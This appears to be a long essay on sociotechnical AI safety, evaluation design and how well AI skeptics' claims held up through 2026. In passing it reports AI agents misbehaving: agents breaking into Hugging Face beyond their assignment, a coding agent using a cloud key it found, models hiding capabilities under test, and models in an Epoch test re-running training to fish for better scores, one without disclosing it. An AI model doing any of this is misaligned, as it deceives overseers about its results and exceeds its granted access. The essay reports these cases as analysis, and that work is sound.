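The payroll data partly support this agenda, since employment held up better where people used AI to assist their work. But employers choose how to use a tool, and the scholars at Data & Society argue that whether it helps workers or replaces them depends on who controls it. A senior lawyer might use a transparent agent to do research she used to give to a junior colleague. Unger and Narayanan favor a market-driven approach and say a growing number of businesses are coming around to their view after being disappointed by automation. Their approach may protect experienced staff whose judgment a company needs, but it offers less to people who have not yet been hired.

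Process traces also raise the artists' complaint in a new form. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already racing to collect these traces, and that Meta has been studying its own employees in order to replace them. A record of how a lawyer revises a memo could train an agent that assists her or one that replaces her, and she may have no say in which. The agenda would therefore need the rules on consent and payment that voice actors have been demanding. Jiang and colleagues think researchers should first ask whether workers want AI's help at all. In their survey, 85 percent of artists never used generative AI in their work.

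## Sociotechnical safety as a partial meeting point

The labor scholars' point that a tool's effects depend on who controls it also applies to its dangers. Sociotechnical safety is the view that an AI system's safety depends on how it is used and the institutions around it, as well as on the model. Accepting this view doesn't require AI ethics scholars to believe in superintelligence or safety researchers to stop fearing it. That helps explain why people from both camps use the term, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

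### Safety on whose terms

In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, the former White House science adviser, published *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* in Science. Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes it as an argument against a narrow technical approach. According to Data & Society's reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda could not settle how to hold AI companies accountable or govern a potentially transformative technology. They wanted safety research to take account of many more people's values and to address current as well as future dangers.

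Lazar and Nelson asked safety researchers to consider a wider set of questions. An engineer who trains a model to refuse requests for help with making poisons would normally test whether it refuses. Lazar and Nelson's argument implies that somebody should also ask who chose the forbidden topics, who can check the company's results, and what happens when a competitor wins customers with a more permissive model.

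In November 2023 Lazar helped organize a two-day meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and AI ethics scholars. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that he wanted to combine "deep technical work" with an equally good understanding of incentives and power. Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher, described how the safety community sustains itself through online forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. She had studied the community's close ties to effective altruism, but also thought AI ethics scholars could learn from how well the safety community organizes.

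At the meeting, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, offered a mathematical link between the two fields. A hospital manager might care about waiting times, infections and nurses' rest, but give a scheduling program a score that counts only the first two. The program can then shorten waiting times by cutting nurses' rest, because doing so doesn't lower its score. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under certain assumptions, a program that keeps optimizing an incomplete score eventually produces results that are arbitrarily bad by the manager's own standards. Safety researchers use such arguments to explain why a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal is dangerous.

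Hadfield-Menell then assumed that each concern belonged to a different person. The same proof then shows that the people whom designers fail to consult end up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits. This gives safety researchers a reason, in their own terms, to include more people. The audience pointed out that the proof treats the concerns as independent, which may not hold in real systems. For example, if tired nurses cause infections, the program can improve even the incomplete score by letting them sleep.

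### Three layers of testing

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned the general idea into a plan for testing. All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind. They divided tests into three layers, each of which takes in more of a system's surroundings:

- **Capability:** what the model and its technical parts do, including its outputs, training data and filters.
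- **Human interaction:** what happens to people who use the system or see its output.
- **Systemic impact:** what happens to society, the economy and the natural environment once many people use it.

Their own example is misinformation, and false medical advice is easy to trace through the layers. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot is safe for parents who ask how much medicine to give a child. At the capability layer, testers could ask it a thousand such questions in several languages and count the wrong doses. At the human interaction layer, they would watch parents use it. Some might check the package, while others might trust a confident answer. At the systemic layer, researchers would look for changes in poisonings nationwide and for signs that clinics were closing their advice lines because fewer people called.

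A hypothetical example shows why the second layer matters. Suppose chatbot A gives the wrong dose in 2 percent of its answers, and 60 percent of the parents who receive a wrong dose follow it. Chatbot B gives the wrong dose in 5 percent of its answers but displays the package instructions beside them, so only 20 percent of parents follow its mistakes. Parents would then follow a wrong dose in 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2 percent of conversations with chatbot A and 0.05 × 0.20 = 1.0 percent of those with chatbot B. A company that tested only capability would choose chatbot A, even though more parents would follow a wrong dose.

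The third layer could reverse the result again. If chatbot B became so popular that clinics closed their advice lines, parents would have nobody to ask when an answer looked odd. If 40 percent of them then followed its mistaken advice, the figure would double to 2 percent without any change to the model.

Weidinger and colleagues don't treat the layers as successive stages. A company can study comparable products to anticipate its own product's effects on society before finishing it. They hold model developers mainly responsible for testing capabilities, application developers for evaluating human interaction, and governments and other outsiders for assessing systemic impact. They also want some tests kept secret from developers, who would otherwise train their models to pass them.

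They acknowledge that no set of tests catches everything. Some harms build up slowly and affect each person only slightly. Their example is the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people had long suspected before evidence for it appeared. Deciding what to test is also a value judgment. A chatbot maker that never recruits parents with poor English for its tests will not learn how those parents understand its answers.

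The framework can include both communities' concerns. Its capability layer covers tests of whether a model produces stereotypes and whether it can help with a cyberattack. Weidinger and colleagues hoped this would help the two communities coordinate, because newer models were bringing their concerns closer together in time. But the framework doesn't settle which tests to fund first, which was much of what the communities had been arguing about.

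### What existing tests missed

The same group then counted the tests that existed. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations that researchers had published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023 and applied to generative AI. They found three gaps:

- **Type of output:** most evaluations covered only text. Four covered audio and none covered video, although AI could already produce convincing voices.
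- **Kind of risk:** few evaluations covered malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, or social, economic and environmental damage.
- **Context:** most evaluations looked at the model alone, and few studied its users or its effects on society.

Coverage was thin even on the most familiar subject, how models represent groups of people or produce toxic content. The researchers found 95 evaluations of it, but 23 percent measured bias by whether a model linked certain jobs with men or women. Two popular tests of this kind were originally designed only to check whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers reused them to measure bias in language models, and the same approach later spread to image generators. A model could do well on such tests and still demean people for their religion, age or disability.

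Rauh and colleagues suggest that the context gap arose partly because companies mostly publish capability tests when they announce a model, and because outsiders can query a commercial model but can't inspect its training data. AI developers are also familiar with automated tests and prefer them. Timing probably contributed too, since ChatGPT was barely a year old when the review ended and long studies of its users had hardly begun. The count covers only publications in English and is now three years old, so it doesn't show how large the gaps are today. Even if researchers filled the gaps, they would still need to establish whether each test measures what it is meant to measure.

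### Safety as a property of the whole system

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, takes his version of the idea from engineers who work on aircraft and other dangerous machines. In their discipline, system safety, they find and control hazards in a whole system, including its operators, managers and rules. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adapts seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. The lessons share the premise that choices about the model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety emerges from how all the parts work together.

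In February 2025, a week after 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, Dobbe (2025) applied this to official policy in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He objected that the report defined safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Its definition of a system included models, filters and user interfaces, but not the people using them. That makes it easy to overlook remedies such as training staff, changing a procedure or banning a use.

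He mainly objected that the experts had confused safety with reliability, which means doing the same job correctly every time. Reliability isn't enough for safety, because a facial recognition system may work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. It isn't always necessary either. Airlines use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but flights can still be safe because pilots receive new measurements on the way and know how to respond to sudden changes.

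Dobbe also criticized the experts for describing harm from malfunctions as unintended and for focusing on users' intentions. Once developers know that a model makes mistakes, they can foresee some of the harm, but ordinary users often can't. He warned that such language could shift responsibility onto the person nearest the accident, as would happen if the companies in Dana's case blamed her for not checking the benefits form.

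In places he criticized the experts more harshly than their text deserved. He acknowledged that they discussed job losses, privacy and the environment, admitted that technical tests often miss hazards, and recommended a system safety approach, though not in their executive summary. His real disagreement with them was about remedies, because they had concentrated on technical ones.

Dobbe concluded that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. One reason is what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limits, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should or should not do. But by Dobbe's own argument, software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting, so a general-purpose model could be safe in a well-designed one. His practical advice is more convincing. For many safety-critical jobs, he would use a simpler system that engineers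 can analyze. A hospital's sepsis alarm, for example, doesn't need the other abilities of a general-purpose model.

Agents make this kind of analysis harder. Engineers have to know a system's parts before they can study how the parts interact, but the coding agent at PocketOS added a part mid-task when it found the key to the company's cloud storage. This supports the warning about flexibility, but it also means engineers would need dependable technical limits on an agent before they could analyze the rest of the system.

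### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Many people in the 2023 dispute treated social harms and existential risk as separate subjects. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that the concerns Timnit Gebru had raised were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that social harms could lead to existential risk. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

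| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each doing limited damage |
| Spread | Quickly reaches almost every part of society | Starts in particular areas, which then make one another worse |
| Example | A machine takes all available resources to make paperclips | Fraud, surveillance and job losses leave society unable to withstand a cyberattack |
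| Suggested oversight | International controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons | Many agencies watching their own sectors and sharing data, as financial regulators do |

Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens closely, and citizens say less in public. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and people no longer trust one another enough to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars. No single AI system intended any of this or was powerful enough to cause it alone.

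Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that such a shock would cause the permanent damage that makes a catastrophe existential.

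She answers the objection that nobody could predict such a complicated process by arguing that its complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor for early warnings. But she does not say where the critical thresholds lie or how anyone would recognize that society was approaching one. A regulator could therefore use her argument to justify watching for connections between harms, but not yet to decide when to act.

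*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like hers for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. In her example, the criticism applies only to the loss of 40 percent of jobs, which probably requires better AI. Surveillance and deepfakes already exist and could do more damage just by spreading.

Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as one of several catastrophes, in a scenario where people lose their jobs to AI until they can't afford to live. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses the idea to answer those who think safety research should cover only catastrophes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to daily conversations with chatbots,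 in which flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy could reinforce one another. This last claim is much weaker than the original, because repeated conversations can harm people without bringing down civilization.

Linking present harms to existential risk may also create a problem for AI ethics scholars. If present harms deserve attention because they could lead to a catastrophe, those that couldn't seem to matter less. The Dutch tax authority wronged thousands of families even if its mistake never threatened the country. Kasirzadeh doesn't deny this and notes that not every social risk has existential implications, but a funder interested only in extinction might still overlook those families.

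### Associations, policy groups and official agendas

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a professional body, combines both communities' vocabularies in its name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite its launch as a sign that people are trying to connect the fields. They also warn that groups can share a conference while talking past one another, so a joint association is little evidence of a real connection until its members produce something that neither side would have produced alone.

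Data & Society at first criticized the term "AI safety". In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, its policy director, Chen (2023), discussed a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris had defined AI safety broadly enough to cover threats to individuals, communities and humanity as a whole. Many people applauded her for mentioning current harms, but Chen objected that the speech still tied policy to "safe AI". By July 2024 Data & Society was trying to change what the term meant. Chen and Jacob Metcalf wrote a policy brief arguing that a system's real-world safety always depends on bureaucracy, labor, social conventions and power as well as design. In a second brief, Serena Oduro and Tamara Kneese asked governments to hire social scientists and consult them when buying AI.

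How safety is defined has practical consequences. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risk with the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which treated discrimination as a safety problem and called for independent audits. Data & Society reports that a federal advisory committee favored the broader definition and urged the US AI Safety Institute to "approach AI safety as an expansive field".

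Official agendas have adopted part of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors, has a new chapter on society's resilience to AI failures and misuse. It also calls for research on how organizations manage safety and on the effects of AI after release. It proposes testing chatbots' effects on mental health through real-world trials, with a cautious, gradual release like that of a new drug. Such trials would belong to the human interaction layer, where Rauh and colleagues found few tests. The contributors acknowledged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

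But the agenda covers only technical research and excludes policy research, so it recognizes that incentives are important but includes no plan to study how to change them. Its glossary also defines an AI system as an application that users can interact with, the same wording that Dobbe had criticized the year before, so users are still not part of the system. The contributors included Mark Nitzberg of IASEAI and Alan Chan, who had led the FAccT paper on agentic systems. No listed contributor gave Data & Society, DAIR or the AI Now Institute as an affiliation. The agenda covers many sociotechnical risks, but it does much less to answer Lazar and Nelson's question about who sets the terms.

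### Criticisms of the term

Critics can fairly call the term "sociotechnical safety" vague. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already noted that safety is defined differently in different contexts, and "sociotechnical" also has several meanings. For Weidinger and her colleagues it mostly requires more kinds of tests, for Dobbe it may mean not using a general-purpose model at all, and for Lazar and Nelson it means giving more people a say. A company could add tests without reconsidering its use of a general-purpose model or giving more people a say.

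One reply is that a broad term prevents arbitrary exclusions. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, whether it concerns bias or a rogue system. Another reply is that each version becomes specific once someone applies it, as the children's medicine example shows. These replies justify using the term to organize research, but not as a standard in a law or a company's promise, because saying "our approach is sociotechnical" doesn't commit anyone to anything.

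That leads to the worry that companies will borrow ethical language without changing what they do, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "superficial co-optation". At the Stanford workshop, researchers from Google DeepMind described focus groups in which members of marginalized groups discussed how a language model should behave. A speaker from Anthropic described a project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a model. The model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's rules and showed slightly less bias. Workshop participants asked whether a company should lead such projects at all, and the DeepMind speakers acknowledged the concern.

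Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, argues that technical language serves companies at least as well. If the main danger is a model with the wrong goals, the companies building such models are also the ones to fix it, and they could make trillions of dollars by succeeding. He was nevertheless a lead writer of the Singapore agenda, which is purely technical in scope. The best protection against borrowed language is probably Weidinger and colleagues' own condition that evaluations must have real consequences. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes how internal councils guide Google DeepMind's choice of tests, and acknowledges that many gaps remain. Outsiders could better judge the company's commitment if they knew when a user study had delayed a product.

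Safety researchers may also object that the term "sociotechnical safety" obscures risks that need technical solutions. For example, a model may detect that it is being tested and hide its capabilities. Consulting the public will not reveal this; that requires a better test or a way to inspect the model. The Singapore agenda treats such behavior as a major problem, and research on hospital procedures does not address it.

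Advocates of sociotechnical safety can answer that they never proposed to replace technical work. Kasirzadeh wants central controls on advanced AI as well as monitoring of social harms, and Weidinger and her colleagues call capability tests a core part of safety evaluation. Some people who fear extinction from AI also say a technical solution would not be enough. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger argued that safety is expensive and benefits everyone, so no company has enough reason to pay for it, and that alignment would not change this. Andrew Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, warned researchers that no technical field is certain to help humanity regardless of who uses its results.

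Even so, money and time are limited, and a term as broad as "sociotechnical safety" can hide a decision to neglect something. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test shows why both kinds of work are necessary. Better management might have caught the mistakes in the test's setup, but it would not have removed the agents' tendency to go beyond their assignment. Researchers have to find a way to train agents out of that tendency, and someone outside the research team needs the authority to halt such tests until they do.

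## Does the record since 2023 refute the skeptics?

How urgent such safeguards are depends partly on what agents can do, which Gebru, Bender and Hanna think companies exaggerate. Four skeptical claims are testable: that models only recombine text, that progress will stall, that agents cannot finish real work, and that agents are too unreliable to use. These three scholars did not make all four claims, and the record at the end of 2026 supports some claims much better than others.

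### Whether models only recombine text

This claim goes back to the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots." It cannot be tested as a definition of understanding, but Bender's 2020 paper with Koller also implied the prediction that a system trained only on text will fail when a task is new enough.

An open mathematical problem tests that prediction well because nobody has written down the answer for a model to copy. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

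Such a checker rejects fluent nonsense. Claude may well have recombined known mathematics, but mathematicians do that too, and we can no longer infer much about what a model can't do from the claim that it "only" recombines what is known.

Skeptics can fairly reply that Bender and Koller's argument may never have covered models that developers also reward for work that passes a check. But then they can't use Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment against the systems people worry about in 2026. The proof also had a human co-author, so it doesn't show what Claude would have managed alone.

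### Whether progress has stalled

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for models that keep improving. Bender said in May 2026 that superintelligence would never arrive, but she gave no date for progress to stop. It would be unfair to accuse these scholars of predicting a stall, though anyone who did expect one by now was wrong.

The best-known measure comes from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task typically takes a person. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, lists METR's estimates:

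| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

Twelve hours is a day and a half of a programmer's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the tasks are in software engineering, though people who share the graph often imply that AI will soon replace knowledge workers in general.

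METR revised its time horizon measure in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. In the original plot, the time horizon had doubled every four months.

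Progress may even have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

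Outsiders can't check this estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. But even the bottom of the range would mean progress had sped up.

### How a capable agent can still be unreliable

An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails at half of all 12-hour tasks. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every hour of work carries the same chance of a fatal mistake, whatever happened before. The agent's chance of finishing a job that would take a person *t* hours is then:

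*chance of finishing = 0.5^(t/12)*

| Length of job for a person | Chance that the agent finishes it |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 2 hours | 89% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% |

A manager who tried the agent on ten-minute jobs would think it nearly perfect, and might then give it a week-long job that it would almost certainly get wrong.

The same thing happens with steps. If the 12-hour job has 120 steps, an agent that gets 99.42 percent of them right will finish about half the time (0.9942^120 ≈ 0.50). To finish 99 percent of the time, it would have to get about 99.99 percent of them right, making about one sixty-ninth as many mistakes. Skeptics can point to the size of that gap. Their opponents can reply that agents will close it in about six doublings, or two years, if the horizon keeps doubling every four months and this simple model holds.

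Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so they don't follow the model exactly. If this agent corrected 90 percent of its mistakes, it would finish the 120-step job about 93 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

An automatic check on the final result helps even more, because the agent can try again whenever the result fails. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 percent chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one correct proof in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent, and the checker will identify it. An agent that issues refunds usually gets one attempt, and no program can check for certain whether it has understood the customer, so AI can still refund the wrong amount even though it can prove a famous conjecture.

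### What the Princeton reliability study found

The most careful test of Gebru's complaint that AI systems are unreliable comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's group at Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that ordinary test scores are ambiguous. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but Narayanan called the second "pretty useless from a deployment perspective".

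The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as the format of dates. They combined the results into scores from 0 to 1:

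- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time.
- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy survives the rewording, faults and format changes.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how badly. The researchers left this out of the overall score, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

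They measured the outcome part of consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

Accuracy rose sharply over the two years, while Narayanan said in July that reliability rose by only "five or ten percentage points". Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the open-ended assistant tasks. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when a user reworded the same request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the assistant tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, so users would not know which ones to double-check.

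*New Paper*, a post about the first version in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, called the findings tentative. The group has since corrected a mistake in its consistency formula and blocked several ways for agents to find the answers, such as copies of the test online. The overall trend held after these changes and the addition of newer models, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

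However, the researchers designed the reliability scores to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent in the Princeton University table succeeded 16.7 percent of the time and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that succeeded 79.1 percent of the time scored 0.81. Every agent also scored at least 0.84 for robustness, which left little room for improvement. Agents fail much less often than they did in 2024, even though their reliability scores have barely changed, but it's still hard to know when they will fail.

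Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that models will become reliable as they become more capable. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but say that current agents are far from perfect and that developers keep giving them harder tasks. They also think the reliability required of an agent should depend on its use. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works unsupervised. Narayanan says that, for now, an agent can be any two of general-purpose, automated and safe to use where the stakes are high, but not all three.

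The evidence supports this narrower claim better than it supports Gebru's. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and a company could build a better agent around the same model than the researchers did.

### Whether agents can finish real work

In May 2026 Hanna asked what automating research even meant, and two groups have since given the question a testable form.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the trials behind STABL's research agenda. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. It could search the web, but the answers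 weren't online. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agent started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. On the personas question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers criticized its drafts, it mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the approach. It left more than half of its model budget unspent both times.

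The engineering went much better. The agent ran hundreds of experiments and repaired its own computing setup, with almost no human help. The collaborators study agents' failures for a living, but 9 of the 11 who answered the question before the trial underestimated the agent, expecting it to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own approaches. The result also suits a thesis that Narayanan and Kapoor hold publicly. But repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, and a test by Epoch AI, a separate research group, also supports the result.

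*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) reports a test in which Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each. The models had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that neither had seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

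Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that their agent had hidden or misrepresented results.

The Epoch test complicates the popular explanation that AI succeeds wherever a computer can check the answer, because these models had a score to improve and still failed. A likely reason is that a training run is slow and its score varies by chance, whereas a proof checker quickly gives a definite answer. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method didn't fully reproduce it either, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem.

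Other tests give similar results. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models, given 12 hours, fell short of the target on 25 machine learning research challenges.

According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch also tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. In an earlier attempt in February, AI had failed at every task a colleague gave it. The tasks differed, so the two results don't measure a rate of progress, but a skeptic who relied on the February result would have been out of date by October.

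These failures can be consistent with METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If people choose the questions and judge the results, an agent that does only the engineering can still save them a great deal of time. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a known score. If very little of it does, agents could speed it up enormously without ever writing a paper that their graders would accept.

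### Which claims survive

| Claim | At the end of 2026 | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail at truly new problems because they only recombine text | Wrong for mathematics that a computer can check | Evidence that people supplied the decisive ideas in the proofs |
| Progress will stall | No sign of it | A year or more in which time horizons barely grow despite heavy spending |
| Agents cannot finish real work | Wrong for much software engineering, mostly right so far for open-ended research | Several agent-written papers that expert graders accept, with every failed attempt reported |
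| Agents are too unreliable to use | Right where stakes are high and nobody checks the work, wrong where somebody does | Agents that succeed on nearly every repeat of an open-ended task and flag their own failures |

Much of the skeptics' case, including their objections about artists' consent and companies' responsibility, never depended on AI's abilities.

The skeptics' opponents have also made claims that could prove wrong. Lifland and colleagues now expect that by the end of 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on AIs alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. If agents have far longer time horizons by then but still fail tests like those of Kirgis and Epoch, that would suggest that long software tasks are a poor guide to research ability. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the gap between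 clean and messy work one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. Kirgis's team and Epoch both plan to repeat their tests with newer models, so part of the answer may come fairly soon.

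## What frontier evaluations can and cannot show

Repeating a test on newer models helps only if the test measures what people want to know. AI ethics scholars were criticizing benchmarks on these grounds before ChatGPT existed. Some have since helped design evaluations, including ones for dangers that had mainly worried safety researchers.

### From criticizing benchmarks to designing tests

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that AI researchers treated high scores on a few influential benchmarks as if they marked progress toward general intelligence. They took their title from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything, and compared the benchmarks to that museum. Any collection of tasks reflects somebody's choice of what to include. The scores might measure something, but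 they lacked construct validity as measures of "general" ability.

Bender and Hanna, who co-wrote the paper with Raji, still use its argument mainly to reject companies' claims. Raji later helped lead a group that included Margaret Mitchell, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), they drew three lessons from the testing of cars, aircraft and medicines: measure performance in the real world, keep revising the measures, and fund institutions to do the work.

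The second lesson is about what to measure as well as how. Officials first blamed car crashes on drivers and responded with licenses and laws against drunk driving. As deaths kept rising, they began to ask whether cars protected their occupants, and European regulators later considered the safety of pedestrians and cyclists too. Evaluations of an AI assistant could likewise consider the other people the assistant deals with as well as its user.

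Wallach's group at Microsoft, which includes well-known fairness researchers, has also examined frontier evaluations. In *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design*, Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2024) listed choices that every evaluator makes, such as how long a test lasts and how to score it. They applied the list to a hypothetical fairness test and three real evaluations of biological threats. Two papers on frontier evaluation, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), cite work on measurement that Wallach and Abigail Jacobs presented at FAccT in 2021.

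### Defining the thing to be measured

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that evaluating generative AI is a problem social scientists already know. Political scientists can't observe democracy directly, and they disagree about what the word means, but they have spent decades measuring it. Wallach and her co-authors adapted a framework from political science that has four levels:

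- **Background concept:** everything that people might mean by a word.
- **Systematized concept:** one explicit definition, including its observable signs and how to combine them.
- **Measurement instruments:** the procedures and tools that detect those signs, such as scoring rules or instructions for human judges.
- **Measurements:** the results.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers would choose the groups, list signs of demeaning text, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease, and then count those signs. Members of those groups can dispute the list before anyone builds the instrument. They might object that it leaves out calling people with disabilities "inspirational", a sign an engineer could easily miss.

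According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers usually skip the second level. For two popular stereotype benchmarks, researchers relied on paid online workers without deciding whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves, so nobody can say exactly what the scores mean.

This careful approach takes time, and developers release new models every few months. Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that adopting their framework would take a lot of work. Members of the group later tried to reduce that work. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built two AI tools that draft definitions and a worksheet for checking them. The tools could save weeks, but they could also defeat part of the purpose, which was to let affected people argue about the definition.

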